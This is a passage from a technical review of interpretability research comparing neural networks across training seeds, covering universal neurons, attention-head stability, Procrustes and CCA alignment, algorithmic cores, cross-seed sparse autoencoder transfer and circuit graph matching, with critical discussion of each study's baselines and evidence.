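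Other universal neurons respond to the previous token, position in the text, grammatical features such as plurals, or topics. Many have near duplicates in the same model. In one model, 105 neurons responded to the marker at the start of a text. Greedy matching can pair all of these with a single neuron in another model, so the percentages do not measure how many distinct neurons the models share.

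A neuron with a close partner in one of the other models usually had a fairly close partner in each of the rest. A universal neuron's correlation with its closest partner differed by about 0.1 on average between the best-matching and worst-matching of the four models. Universal neurons also had larger weights than most neurons in their own model, and their activations were usually low but occasionally very high.

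Gurnee and colleagues also compared the networks without matching neurons, by using each neuron's output weights to estimate which words it makes more or less likely. From about the middle of the network onwards, more and more neurons raised the probability of a related set of words, such as years. In the last few layers, neurons that lower such probabilities became much more common. All five GPT-2 medium models showed this pattern, as did five Pythia models of different sizes. The networks therefore have similar kinds of neurons at similar relative depths, even though about 99 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 medium have no close individual counterpart.

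In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five GPT-2 small models through training. They judged whether a neuron was universal by comparing its model with one other model at a time, instead of averaging over four, and used only 5 million tokens.

| Training steps | Universal at a cut-off of 0.4 | Universal at a cut-off of 0.5 | Universal at a cut-off of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
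| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Most universal neurons had appeared by the first of these checkpoints, and more than 80 percent of them were still universal at the next. However, each 0.1 increase in the cut-off removes about half of the universal neurons, and Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose the cut-off.

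Nandan and colleagues also set neurons' outputs to zero. Ablating the universal neurons this way changed the model's predictions a great deal, most of all in the first layer, while ablating the non-universal ones changed them very little. If the second group contained all the non-universal neurons, as they write in places, the model could lose about 94 percent of its MLP neurons with almost no effect on its predictions, which is hard to believe. Elsewhere they call this group control neurons, which might mean it was a smaller sample. Until that is clear, the experiment supports the claim that universal neurons matter, but not that the rest are unimportant.

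### Attention heads

Heads are easier to compare than neurons in one respect. A head's attention pattern records how much each token attends to each earlier token, and the tokens are the same in both networks, so their patterns can be compared directly. The symmetries inside a head also don't affect its pattern.

Bali and colleagues used these patterns in the largest comparison of heads across seeds so far. They trained 1,210 networks in 26 configurations. Twenty-four of the configurations covered every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, MLP blocks or none, and Adam or AdamW as the optimizer. The other two, one trained with Adam and one with AdamW, used the GPT-2 small design, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The researchers used 50 seeds for each smaller configuration and 5 for each larger one, and trained the smaller networks on 2 billion tokens of text each and the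 larger ones on 9 billion.

For a prompt of T tokens, a head's pattern is a T × T matrix whose rows each sum to 1. The causal mask, which stops tokens from attending to later ones, sets everything above the diagonal to zero. Bali and colleagues wrote out each matrix as one long vector and compared two heads by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 for identical patterns. They calculated a head's stability in three steps:

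1. Average the cosine between head i of one network and head j of another over 100 prompts.
2. Take the highest average among all the heads j in the same layer of the other network.
3. Average this highest value over all the other networks of the same configuration.

This is greedy matching, so several heads can share a partner.

In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, the average stability was 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth, and was higher again towards the end. In most 4-, 8- and 12-layer configurations, the least stable layer came after the most stable one. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40 and 80 percent of the way through the network, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was wider than in shallower models.

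Trott found that heads with a recognisable role can appear in different layers in different seeds, so comparing heads only within a layer could miss some counterparts. Bali and colleagues checked for this by letting heads match across all layers. Stability rose only slightly, which they attributed to the larger pool of candidates, and most heads still matched best with heads at a similar depth. Middle-layer heads were more likely to have their best match a layer or so away.

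Training with AdamW instead of Adam made heads more stable. AdamW differs from Adam in applying weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each training step. The gain was clear in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLP blocks, but small in the 2- and 4-layer models with MLP blocks. The models predicted text about equally well with either optimizer. For the smaller models, the two training set-ups were otherwise the same. The GPT-2 small models also differed in learning rate, 0.00005 with Adam and 0.0001 with AdamW, so weight decay may not be the only cause of the difference in their stability.

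Bali and colleagues tried weight decay because they had noticed that layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in all 18 configurations with at least four layers, though it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. The 2-layer models are uninformative here because a correlation calculated from two points is always 1 or −1.

Stability fell sharply as prompts grew longer, especially in the middle layers. Bali and colleagues found this by cutting 20 texts of 50 words to between 5 and 40 words, so that only the length varied. They suggest that longer prompts involve more varied interactions between tokens, which separate training runs handle differently.

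### How much similarity to expect without a shared head

Attention patterns contain no negative numbers, so the cosine similarity between two of them can't be negative. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first row of the matrix is identical for all heads. The stability score also takes the best of 8, 12 or 16 candidates. Unrelated heads will therefore score well above zero. Bali and colleagues don't compare their scores with a chance level or with untrained networks in either the main text or the appendices.

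A simple case shows how large the effect can be. Let one head spread its attention evenly over all the tokens available to it, and let another give all its attention to a single token each time, for instance the previous one. These heads do quite different things, but for a prompt of T tokens the cosine between their patterns is

√[(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T) / T]

which is 0.68 for 5 tokens, 0.54 for 10 and 0.30 for 50. The cosine falls with length although neither head has changed. Part of the drop in stability with longer prompts could come from this. Two heads with the same pattern would still score 1 at every length, so longer prompts separate real counterparts from accidental ones better, and scores from short prompts deserve less trust.

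*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a similar warning about heads that attend to one particular earlier token. Its simulations of random attention show that a head needs to give that token 72 percent of its attention to stand out from chance in a context of 4 tokens, but only 16 percent in a context of 16 tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues note that trained heads also share a tendency to put all their attention on the first token, and propose that this switches a head off. In GPT-2 medium, the median head reads about 19 times less from the first token than from other tokens, so a head that attends only there adds almost nothing to the residual stream. If two heads each give 70 percent of their attention to the first token and the remaining 30 percent to entirely different tokens, their attention patterns have a cosine similarity of about 0.84.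 That is higher than the average for layer 5, even though the informative parts of the two patterns are entirely different.

Different models also distribute attention similarly over meaningless text. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares how much attention each token receives in different models, without matching individual heads. Within a group of Pythia models, agreement was 0.83 on real text, 0.72 when the words were in random order, and 0.60 on random tokens. The scrambled texts also differed from the real ones in length, so these figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the agreement clearly doesn't depend on the models interpreting the text in the same way.

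Untrained networks would probably score high on the stability measure too. Their query and key weights are small, so their heads spread attention fairly evenly and their attention patterns look alike. A rough calculation from the starting weights and prompt length reported by Bali and colleagues gives a cosine similarity of about 0.8 between the attention patterns of two untrained heads. If that estimate is right, a trained layer with a stability of 0.70 is less stable than it would have been before training.

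This also offers another explanation for the effect of weight decay. Smaller query and key weights give flatter attention, and flat patterns match each other whether or not the heads have the same role. The link between large query weights and low stability could arise in the same way. One test is to check whether AdamW also makes the heads within a single network more alike. If within-network similarity rose as much as stability did, the gain in stability would not be evidence that the seeds had converged on the same heads.

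Bali and colleagues separately measured how similar the heads within a layer are to each other. Heads were much alike in the early and late layers and most distinct in the middle layers. Stability was also high in the early and late layers and lowest in the middle. The high stability is partly automatic, because if all the heads in a layer have nearly the same pattern, any of them will closely match a head in another network.

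Within-layer similarity can't simply be subtracted from stability, because it is an average over all the other heads, while stability takes the best match. A fairer baseline would be each head's best match among the other heads of its own layer. With invented baselines of 0.95 in the first layer and 0.40 in the fifth, stabilities of 1.0 and 0.70 would exceed the baseline by 0.05 and 0.30. The fifth layer would then have the stronger evidence of specific heads that recur across seeds, reversing the ranking by stability alone. This baseline would overcorrect for a network that really has duplicate heads, which is one reason to report both numbers.

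The dip in the middle layers is probably real. All the layers of a model had the same prompts, mask and number of candidates, so none of these can explain why the middle layers scored lower. Li and colleagues also found their image classifiers hardest to match in the fourth of five convolutional layers, and Nandan and colleagues found that universal neurons were least persistent in layers 2 to 5 of 12. The dip may mean that middle-layer heads differ more between seeds, or just that they have fewer generic patterns in common.

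Matching heads by their attention patterns also ignores what each head writes to the residual stream. The pattern only shows where a head reads from, so two heads can have identical patterns and pass on different information. Evidence that two heads have the same role would have to include their outputs or the effect of removing them.

### Whether the unstable heads matter most

Bali and colleagues removed heads, but only to compare their importance within one network. They set each head's output to zero and recorded the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In each layer, they correlated the heads' stability with that rise. The correlations were small and noisy but tended to become more negative in deeper layers. They conclude that unstable heads matter more in later layers than in earlier ones, and that the most critical components may be the hardest to reproduce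 in another training run.

The evidence for this is weak. With 8 heads in a layer, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.7 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and the correlations here were small. They also came from one network per configuration, with perplexity measured on the same 100 short prompts. Heads that mostly attend to the first token could produce the same trend, since they match each other easily and removing them has little effect. They would count as stable and unimportant, making the other heads in the layer look unstable and important by comparison.

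Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream agreed better across seeds than the heads did, whichever training method they used. They suggest that this is why networks with different heads give similar outputs. However, they compared heads using the cosine between attention patterns, and the stream using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two networks place the same pairs of inputs close together or far apart. The two measures have different chance levels, so the stream's higher score does not by itself show that networks share more of the stream than of the heads.

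## Matching subspaces

Two networks can hold the same quantities even when no single neuron or head in one matches any in the other. Suppose network A stores two uncorrelated quantities, u and v, with equal variance, in one coordinate each. Network B stores (u + v)/√2 in one coordinate and (u − v)/√2 in the other. Every coordinate of A then correlates with every coordinate of B at 0.71 or −0.71, so pairing coordinates finds only partial matches. Together, however, B's two coordinates contain the same information as A's.

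Pairing coordinates works even worse when a network mixes more of them. If 512 coordinates vary equally and independently, then after a random rotation, a typical coordinate's best match correlates with it at only about 0.15. Because the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary, researchers compare subspaces instead. A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of some chosen directions.

### Procrustes alignment

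To align two networks, a researcher runs both on the same n inputs and records their activations at one layer in matrices A and B. Each matrix has a row for every input and a column for every coordinate, with the column averages subtracted. Orthogonal Procrustes alignment looks for the matrix R that minimises

‖AR − B‖_F, subject to RᵀR = I

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The condition restricts R to rotations and reflections. Schönemann published an exact solution in 1966, which *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) uses to align one model's activations for text in different languages:

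AᵀB = UΣVᵀ, R = UVᵀ

The left-hand equation is a singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a rotation, a rescaling along perpendicular axes and another rotation. Procrustes keeps the rotations and drops the rescaling.

The method ignores how the two sets of activations are oriented and centred, but it counts any stretching as a mismatch. Directions with high variance dominate the error, so the fit can be good even when an important low-variance signal doesn't match. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) points out that the method also needs paired inputs and, in its basic form, equal numbers of coordinates.

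Rotations often work well. The same paper cites a 2021 study by Csiszárik and colleagues in which a rotation aligned the later layers of separately trained convolutional networks as accurately as a general linear map. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) aligned language models each trained on a different language. For English and French, after one rotation, the nearest vector in the other model was the correct match up to 98 percent of the time. Neither a more flexible linear map nor a small neural network improved on this.

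Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether a rotation is also good enough to control a model. For each word, they calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases a language model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the directions for 300 other words. These directions steered the receiving model 92 percent as well as directions transferred by the best general linear map. This result was not inevitable, because later layers could in principle compensate for any invertible change of coordinates. But the comparison favors the rotation, because a general map has about twice as many free parameters and overfits more easily.

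### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) allows more than rotations. It looks for a weighted sum of A's coordinates and a weighted sum of B's coordinates that correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ₁ = max over w and v of wᵀC_AB v / √(wᵀC_AA w · vᵀC_BB v)

Here w and v are the weight vectors, C_AA and C_BB are the covariance matrices of the two sets of activations, and C_AB is the matrix of covariances between them. CCA then finds the next most correlated pair of sums, requiring each new sum to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same network. The resulting canonical correlations are the singular values of C_AA^(−1/2) C_AB C_BB^(−1/2).

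Applying an invertible linear map to either network's activations doesn't change any of these correlations. CCA therefore perfectly matches the two absolute-value networks described earlier, while Procrustes doesn't.

Because of this flexibility, CCA doesn't account for how much variance a direction has, so a barely active direction can count as much as the main one. CCA can also give a perfect score automatically when the activations take few distinct values, as in the Markov chain experiment below.

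### Extracting an algorithmic core

Both methods can find directions that correlate across networks but play no part in the task. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, therefore first looks for the subspace that matters within each network, and only then compares networks. The procedure, Algorithmic Core Extraction (ACE), has six steps:

1. Run the network on N inputs, record the D activation coordinates at one layer, and subtract their averages. This gives H, an N × D matrix.
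2. Choose K outputs relevant to the task, such as the scores of the possible answers. For each input, calculate the Jacobian, a K × D matrix of derivatives showing how much each output changes as each coordinate changes. Stack the N Jacobians into one matrix J.
3. Calculate the singular value decomposition HJᵀ = UΣVᵀ.
4. Keep the first r columns of U, written Uᵣ. The columns of HᵀUᵣ span the core. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the same subspace, P = QQᵀ projects any activation onto the core.
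5. Replace each activation h with Ph to keep only the core, which tests sufficiency, or with h − Ph to remove it, which tests necessity.
6. Write the activations in core coordinates, z = Qᵀh, and fit a matrix that predicts one core state from another.

Each entry of HJᵀ is the dot product of an activation with a gradient, so a direction contributes only if the activations vary along it and the outputs respond to it. If there is only one output and its gradient g is the same for all inputs, the core is the direction HᵀHg, along which the activations tend to move as the output rises. For two classes and a least-squares readout, Schiffman shows that this direction is the difference between the average activations of the two classes.

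The eigenvalues of the fitted matrix, called an operator, can be compared across networks without any alignment. Suppose one network's operator A predicts the next core state as z(t+1) ≈ Az(t), and a second network's core coordinates are Mz for some invertible matrix M. The second network's operator is then MAM⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues as A. Eigenvalues are the factors by which an operator scales states along its characteristic directions, and complex eigenvalues describe rotation.

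### Markov chains

Schiffman first trained three one-layer transformers, each with 64 activation coordinates, on sequences from a Markov chain with four states arranged in a ring. At each step the chain stays put with probability 0.75 and moves to the next state with probability 0.25. The networks' weights had almost nothing in common across seeds, but each network had a three-dimensional core. Accuracy was 0.748 both with the whole network and with the core alone. Removing the core lowered accuracy to between 0.24 and 0.26, about the same as chance (0.25).

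The cores lay in almost perpendicular subspaces. Two cores had an overlap of about 0.03 (1 means identical), and the angles between them ranged from roughly 75 to 90 degrees. Independent starting weights would produce about this much overlap, since two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space have an average overlap of 3/64, or 0.047.

CCA nevertheless found an almost perfect match. Schiffman gives the mean canonical correlation as near 0.99, but the individual values imply a mean of 0.975 to 0.985, because the third correlation in each pair of networks is only 0.93 to 0.96. The operators that predict the next core state also had nearly the same eigenvalues in all three networks: a pair at 0.75 ± 0.25i and a third between 0.48 and 0.51. The true chain's eigenvalues are 0.75 ± 0.25i and 0.50, leaving aside the eigenvalue of 1 that every Markov chain has.

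Most of this agreement follows from the task. The next state depends only on the current one, so a successful network has to distinguish four cases. If its activation depends only on the current state, the activations are four points, which span at most three dimensions once centred. The four correct sets of predictions span three dimensions once centred, so in a network with a linear readout the four activations must too. Any two such sets of centred points are related by an invertible linear map, so all three canonical correlations must be 1.

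The eigenvalues also follow from encoding the current state. Without any network, the current state can be written as a 1 in one of four slots and 0 in the others. The least-squares operator that predicts the next state from this code is the chain's transition matrix, up to a transpose that doesn't affect the eigenvalues. A core that merely copies the current token would therefore have the same eigenvalues as the chain. The agreement between eigenvalues shows that all three networks encode the current state, but not that they simulate the chain.

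To measure how much similarity arises by chance, Schiffman trained twelve more networks on the same chain and compared their cores with other subspaces of the same size. Random subspaces of different trained networks had first and second canonical correlations of 0.89 and 0.65. ACE applied to untrained networks gave 0.90 and 0.79. Only the third correlation clearly distinguished the trained cores. It was 0.95 for them, 0.16 for random subspaces and 0.45 for untrained networks. Removing a random subspace left accuracy at 0.75.

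The three directions with the highest variance did as well as the core in every test and spanned almost the same subspace. However, the three directions that CCA matched best across whole networks were neither sufficient nor necessary, which is a good reason to run the ablations before interpreting a correlation. These controls show that training produces cores that separate the states. They can't show whether a network could succeed without such a core, though the argument above suggests that it could not.

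### Modular addition

Networks can differ more on modular addition. Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 53, where the answer wraps round to 0 after 52. The networks memorised the half of the 2,809 possible sums used for training early on. Their accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until it rose sharply around epoch 800, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Compact cores that were necessary and sufficient appeared at the same time.

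In each core, Schiffman averaged the activations for each answer c and fitted an operator that turns the average for c into the average for c + 1. Before grokking, the operator's eigenvalues were scattered inside the unit circle in the complex plane. At grokking they moved onto the circle, so the operator acts as a set of rotations. Each mode is a rotation through k/53 of a full turn, and there are 26 possible modes. Each of the three networks used more modes than the one it needed, and the modes differed between networks, much like the variation in frequencies that Chughtai and colleagues found.

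Part of this result is also automatic. An operator that moves every answer exactly one step must return each answer to its starting point after 53 steps, so all its eigenvalues lie on the unit circle. With 52 dimensions, such an operator exists even for 53 arbitrary points in general position. A core of about 15 dimensions leaves much less freedom, so it is more informative to test whether the operator predicts steps between answers that Schiffman left out of the fit. Even if it does, the operator describes only how a network arranges its answers. Studies that trace the whole circuit are needed to show how the network combines the two numbers.

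The results of comparing cores also depend on when training stops. With weight decay on for 20,000 epochs, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50, and the number of modes approached 26. In copies of the networks trained without weight decay from epoch 900 onward, the cores stayed compact. With continued weight decay, the number of dimensions sufficient for the task hardly changed, but researchers would have had to remove many more to stop the networks from performing it. Networks that use different modes soon after grokking might therefore look much more alike later, when nearly every mode is active in all of them.

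Schiffman explains the growth by the way weight decay penalises squared weights. One mode of strength 1 costs 1² = 1, while two modes of strength ½ cost only ¼ + ¼ = ½. If the modes use separate weights and contribute equally, spreading the work over more of them is always cheaper. The same pressure should make networks generalise sooner when more modes are available. For a modulus p, the predicted delay between memorising and generalising is

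τ = −Ω log(1 − p_c/p)

where Ω is inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay and p_c is the modulus below which grokking never happens. Experiments with 12 seeds per setting fitted this well, with p_c at about 21, and networks trained with p = 11, 13 or 17 did not generalise within 50,000 steps. A larger modulus also brings more training examples, so Schiffman gave networks extra examples while keeping p at 31. The delay stayed within about a third of the value predicted for that modulus, whereas an explanation based on the amount of data was wrong by a factor of two to four.

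### Subject–verb agreement

The same method found a one-dimensional core for verb agreement in six pretrained language models: three sizes of GPT-2, LLaMA-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. Schiffman used 1,200 prompts such as "The key to the cabinets", in which a second noun differs in number from the subject. The target output was the margin

(score of "are" + score of "were") − (score of "is" + score of "was")

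Performance is measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen plural prompt gets a higher margin than a randomly chosen singular one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the preferences are fully reversed. Across the six models, the AUC was 0.81 to 0.93 normally and 0.92 to 1.00 when only the core axis was kept. Reflecting activations through the axis reduced it to between 0.02 and 0.09. After "The key next to the cabinets", the reflection cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. The reflection also caused agreement errors in longer generated text, including errors in verbs that were not part of the margin. GPT-2 Medium, for example, wrote that "all men is created equal".

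Removing the axis left an AUC of 0.10 to 0.24, well below chance, so the models were still using some information about number but getting the answer wrong. They were probably following the other noun, which had the opposite number in these prompts. The intervention disables agreement with the subject, but other number information remains outside the core.

To compare models, Schiffman correlated the positions of the same prompts along each model's axis. The correlations were 0.92 to 0.97 within the GPT-2 family and 0.62 to 0.94 between families. But ACE selects an axis for its effect on the margin, and the position along the axis predicts the margin almost linearly. The correlation between positions on two models' axes is therefore roughly the correlation between their margins. Any two models that usually choose the right verb will correlate highly, whichever heads and neurons they use to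 find the subject.

The paper reports that correlations stay positive after removing the effects of the subject's number and the other noun's number. It plots this control beside controls that use shuffled prompts, but doesn't give the values. Any remaining agreement could come from a shared mechanism, or from wording that makes certain prompts harder for every model. A stricter control would check whether the axes agree more closely than the models' final margins do.

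The more informative result is that a single axis is enough in all six models, though this is less surprising because the axis was in the last eighth of the layers in every model. In GPT-2 Large, it was at the final state, where the map to the output scores is linear, so a single margin can produce only a one-dimensional core. However, the core was still nearly one-dimensional one layer earlier, so linearity at the output does not fully explain the result.

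### Picking the right name

Choosing "Mary" as the recipient in the sentences about Mary and John takes more than comparing two verb forms. Schiffman used pairs of prompts that differed only in which of two names appeared twice, which changed the right answer. In the same six models, a core of 7 to 21 dimensions at the last token was sufficient, and reflecting activations through it reversed the answer. The core was not necessary, since the AUC stayed between 0.80 and 1.00 after it was removed.

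Schiffman then extracted two cores, one at the second occurrence of the repeated name, in the first half of the layers, and one at the last token, about three-quarters of the way through the layers or later. Together the two cores had 16 to 143 dimensions, or 1.6 to 4.8 percent of those available. The table gives AUCs across the six models for these cores and for equal numbers of highest-variance directions and random directions.

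| Intervention | Core | Highest variance | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only these directions at both tokens | 0.99–1.00 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.50–0.52 |
| Remove them at both tokens | 0.53–0.55 | 0.64–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Reflect at the repeated name only | 0.00–0.05 | 0.01–0.33 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Reflect at the last token only | 0.00–0.08 | 0.15–0.63 | 0.98–1.00 |

Keeping only the highest-variance directions works nearly as well as keeping the core, so testing for sufficiency barely distinguishes the two. Removal distinguishes them better, but Schiffman chose the core sizes so that removal would lower the AUC to 0.55 or less on these prompts. On new sentences with new names, the AUC after removal was 0.53 to 0.69, and the three largest models were all at about 0.65 or higher. The cores contain most, but not all, of what these models need for the task.

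Next, Schiffman used only ordinary runs to fit an operator that predicts the core state at the last token from the core state at the repeated name. Schiffman tested the operator by replacing the core state at the repeated name with the one from the partner prompt and measuring the change at the last token. The operator predicted 61 to 87 percent of that change, while operators fitted to shuffled pairs predicted about zero.

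Schiffman carried an operator from one model to another by fitting linear maps between the models' cores on half of a shared set of prompt pairs, then tested the carried operator on the other half. On average, it predicted 60 percent of the change in the receiving model, compared with 77 percent for that model's own operator and about zero when the maps came from shuffled prompts. Predicting the same fixed direction of change every time also accounts for some of the change, and the carried operator removed 49 percent of the error left by that simpler prediction.

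This is the best evidence in the paper for a shared mechanism, because an operator fitted in one model predicts the result of an intervention in another. The models could still use different heads or intermediate steps. If both models encode, at both tokens, the two names and which one is repeated, linear maps can translate those quantities between the models, and the operators will agree. A separate control on the single-token cores removed the effects of all the task variables and the sentence template. The three leading canonical correlations between models still averaged 0.65, 0.58 and 0.52, compared with 0.29, 0.25 and 0.23 for shuffled prompts. So the labels don't fully explain the agreement, although other features of the shared prompts could contribute.

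### Applying one network's sparse autoencoder to another

*Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a preprint by the independent researcher Jordan McCann, compares whole residual streams instead of task-specific cores. It covers the small bracket-tracking transformers described earlier and nine seeds of Pythia-70m, a language model with 512 coordinates in its residual stream. McCann trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on these networks, then tried to use one network's SAE on another.

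An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which adds up the features' directions to rebuild the activation. In most layers, at least 98 percent of the decoder directions from one seed had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a direction from another seed. The best match for each direction had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9. Researchers often take such numbers as evidence that two networks learned the same features.

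McCann found that one seed's SAE reconstructed another seed's activations poorly. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average activation. In Pythia it was negative from the third layer on, and its mean at different points in the network ranged from −2.11 to 0.75. Rotating the second network's activations with a single Procrustes fit raised it to between 0.85 and 0.99. In the bracket networks it rose to between 0.976 and 0.990, within 0.025 of the SAE's score on its own network. The rotation also worked for bracket networks that shared no weights.

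The close match between decoder directions is hard to reconcile with a large rotation. If a random rotation separates the networks, it should separate their feature directions too. Among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the closest one to any given direction has a cosine of less than 0.2 with it. The decoder directions may match because the SAEs all started from the same random weights and training moved the directions only a little. Starting weights can strongly affect which features an SAE learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same layer of the same model, changing only the SAE's seed, and just 30 percent of the features recurred. Repeating McCann's comparison with different SAE seeds would test this explanation.

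The restored reconstruction is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the bracket networks, the SAE explained 0.94 to 0.98 of the variance in random noise, provided the noise had the same mean and covariance as the real activations. A rotation that lines up the main directions of variance could therefore restore most of the explained variance even if the features did not correspond.

Comparing when features are active is a better test. McCann correlated each feature's activity on its own network with its activity on another network's activations for the same text. In Pythia, the average correlation was at most 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 afterwards. Depending on the layer, 15 to 51 percent of features reached a correlation of 0.5. The rotation recovers a correspondence between some features but leaves many others poorly matched. A rotation may be too restrictive. In *Transferring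 Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) instead used general linear maps with a shift to transfer SAEs between models of different sizes. Jointly trained dictionaries need no separate alignment step.

### Whether the rotation is random

McCann also claims that the rotation between two seeds is statistically indistinguishable from one drawn at random, with all rotations equally likely. For a d × d rotation R,

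‖R − I‖_F² = 2d − 2·trace(R)

where I is the identity matrix and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. A random rotation has a trace close to zero, so its distance from the identity should be about √(2d), or 32 for d = 512. The measured average was 31.99. The angles of the eigenvalues also matched those of random rotations, with a p-value of 1.000.

These tests can't establish that the rotation has no structure. A matrix that moves every coordinate one place along, and the last coordinate back to the start, is completely regular. It would still pass both tests, because its trace is exactly zero and its eigenvalues are evenly spaced round the unit circle. McCann checked separately that the rotations are not close to any reordering of coordinates, but the same shift along a different set of axes would pass that check too. In the post *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann asks readers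 to scrutinise in particular the claim that the rotation has no structure.

There is good evidence for the more modest conclusion that the coordinates of two seeds are largely unrelated, which the symmetries of the residual stream would also suggest. Coordinates also change during training. An SAE trained on the final version of one Pythia network had an explained variance of −0.86 when transferred between that version and an early checkpoint, and a rotation raised it to 0.73. This result comes from only one layer and one pair of checkpoints, but it suggests that a failed transfer doesn't necessarily indicate a difference between seeds.

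### Matching activations with different circuits

Two networks can have matching activations after a layer even if they compute those activations differently. Suppose each of the two absolute-value networks writes its answer, |x|, to a single direction of a residual stream. One rotation makes the two streams identical, so comparing them only after this step would not reveal that one network added a positive and a negative part while the other used a direct path.

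The bracket networks seem to be a case of this kind. Their activations aligned well, but their weights did not, and the effects of removing components from one network poorly predicted the effects in another. McCann set a target correlation of 0.99 for these effects, and every pair of seeds fell far short of it. Each correlation covers just ten components. The preprint lists a causal test and a predictive test, but both used the same measurement across seeds.

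McCann then searched for a rotation that would align weights and activations together, minimising

(1 − λ) · (weight error) + λ · (activation error)

for five values of λ from 0 to 100. For every λ above 0, both errors were worse than at λ = 0. McCann concludes that the best rotation for the weights and the best one for the activations lie in separate regions. But at λ = 0.1, a solution with both errors larger can't be the minimum, so the search must have missed a better one. At λ = 10 and λ = 100 the weight error has a negative coefficient, which rewards making it larger. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a better joint alignment.

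Steering vectors are a more direct test of whether later layers use matching directions in the same way. A steering vector is a direction added to a network's activations to change its behaviour. McCann built these vectors in one seed from the difference between average activations on two kinds of input, then added them unchanged to other seeds. In the bracket networks that shared output weights, a vector for nesting depth worked equally well in other seeds. A vector that suppressed the "invalid sequence" signal needed about four times the strength. A third vector, for closing brackets, reduced accuracy in the other seeds at a strength that had no effect in its own.

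In Pythia, where the seeds shared no weights, vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers all changed the other seeds' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original seed's. McCann calls this inverted transfer, but the measure, KL divergence, doesn't show in which direction the predictions moved. The results therefore show that an unrotated vector disrupts another network, but not that it has the opposite effect.

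The preprint's abstract says that a Procrustes fit transfers steering vectors between models, but its experiments used only unrotated vectors. *Features of SAEs are universal* lists improved steering after rotation as a prediction. In Murphy and Brostow's experiment on other models, rotated word directions did steer the receiving model, which supports the general idea. This shows that later layers in both models turn corresponding directions into corresponding words. It doesn't identify the heads and neurons responsible, which may differ even when the directions match.

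## Matching features and the connections between them

Two networks can have the same features and connect them differently. Suppose both have features for "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin" that are active on the same sentences. On the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the "Dallas" feature in one network might activate "Texas", which then activates "Austin". In the other, "Dallas" might activate "Austin" directly, while "Texas" is active but doesn't affect the answer. Matching the features, or the subspaces they span, would not reveal this difference. A researcher who wants to show that the networks share a circuit also has to match the connections.

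Matching both features and connections means treating each circuit as a graph. The nodes are parts of the network, such as heads or learned features, and the edge weights measure how strongly one part affects another. *Circuit Tracing* describes one method for drawing such graphs for language models. It replaces the model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each CLT feature reads from one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The researcher then traces how the active features affect one another and the answer on a particular prompt, which produces an attribution graph.

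### The graph alignment problem

An adjacency matrix A lists a circuit's edges, with A(i, j) as the weight of the edge from node i to node j. Let B be the matrix for a circuit of the same size in another network. The order of the nodes is arbitrary, so comparing the two matrices entry by entry is meaningless, as *A Provably Convergent and Practical Algorithm for Gromov--Wasserstein Optimal Transport* (2026) points out for graphs in general. One first has to reorder B. If the permutation matrix P pairs node i in A with node π(i) in B, the reordered matrix is PBPᵀ, and the problem is to find the P that maximises

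Σᵢⱼ A(i, j) · B(π(i), π(j)) + λ · Σᵢ S(i, π(i))

The first sum is large when strong edges in A line up with strong edges in B. Maximising it is the same as minimising the distance between A and PBPᵀ. S is an optional table of similarities between nodes, such as correlations between feature activations, and λ sets the weight given to these similarities.

Without the edge term, this is the same problem as matching neurons, which the Hungarian algorithm solves quickly because each pair adds a fixed amount to the total. Adding the edge term makes it a quadratic assignment problem, because an edge involves two nodes and the value of pairing i with π(i) then depends on how all the other nodes are paired. This problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in reasonable time, so researchers approximate the solution. Two graphs of 20 nodes can be matched in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways.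 *Alignment Matters Inside and Out in Equivariant Graph Flow Matching* (2026) either relaxes the problem or takes the best of a random set of permutations. *Joint Optimal Transport and Embedding for Network Alignment* (2025) uses soft matches, in which one node can partly match several others, and a parameter that sets the weight of node similarity relative to edge structure.

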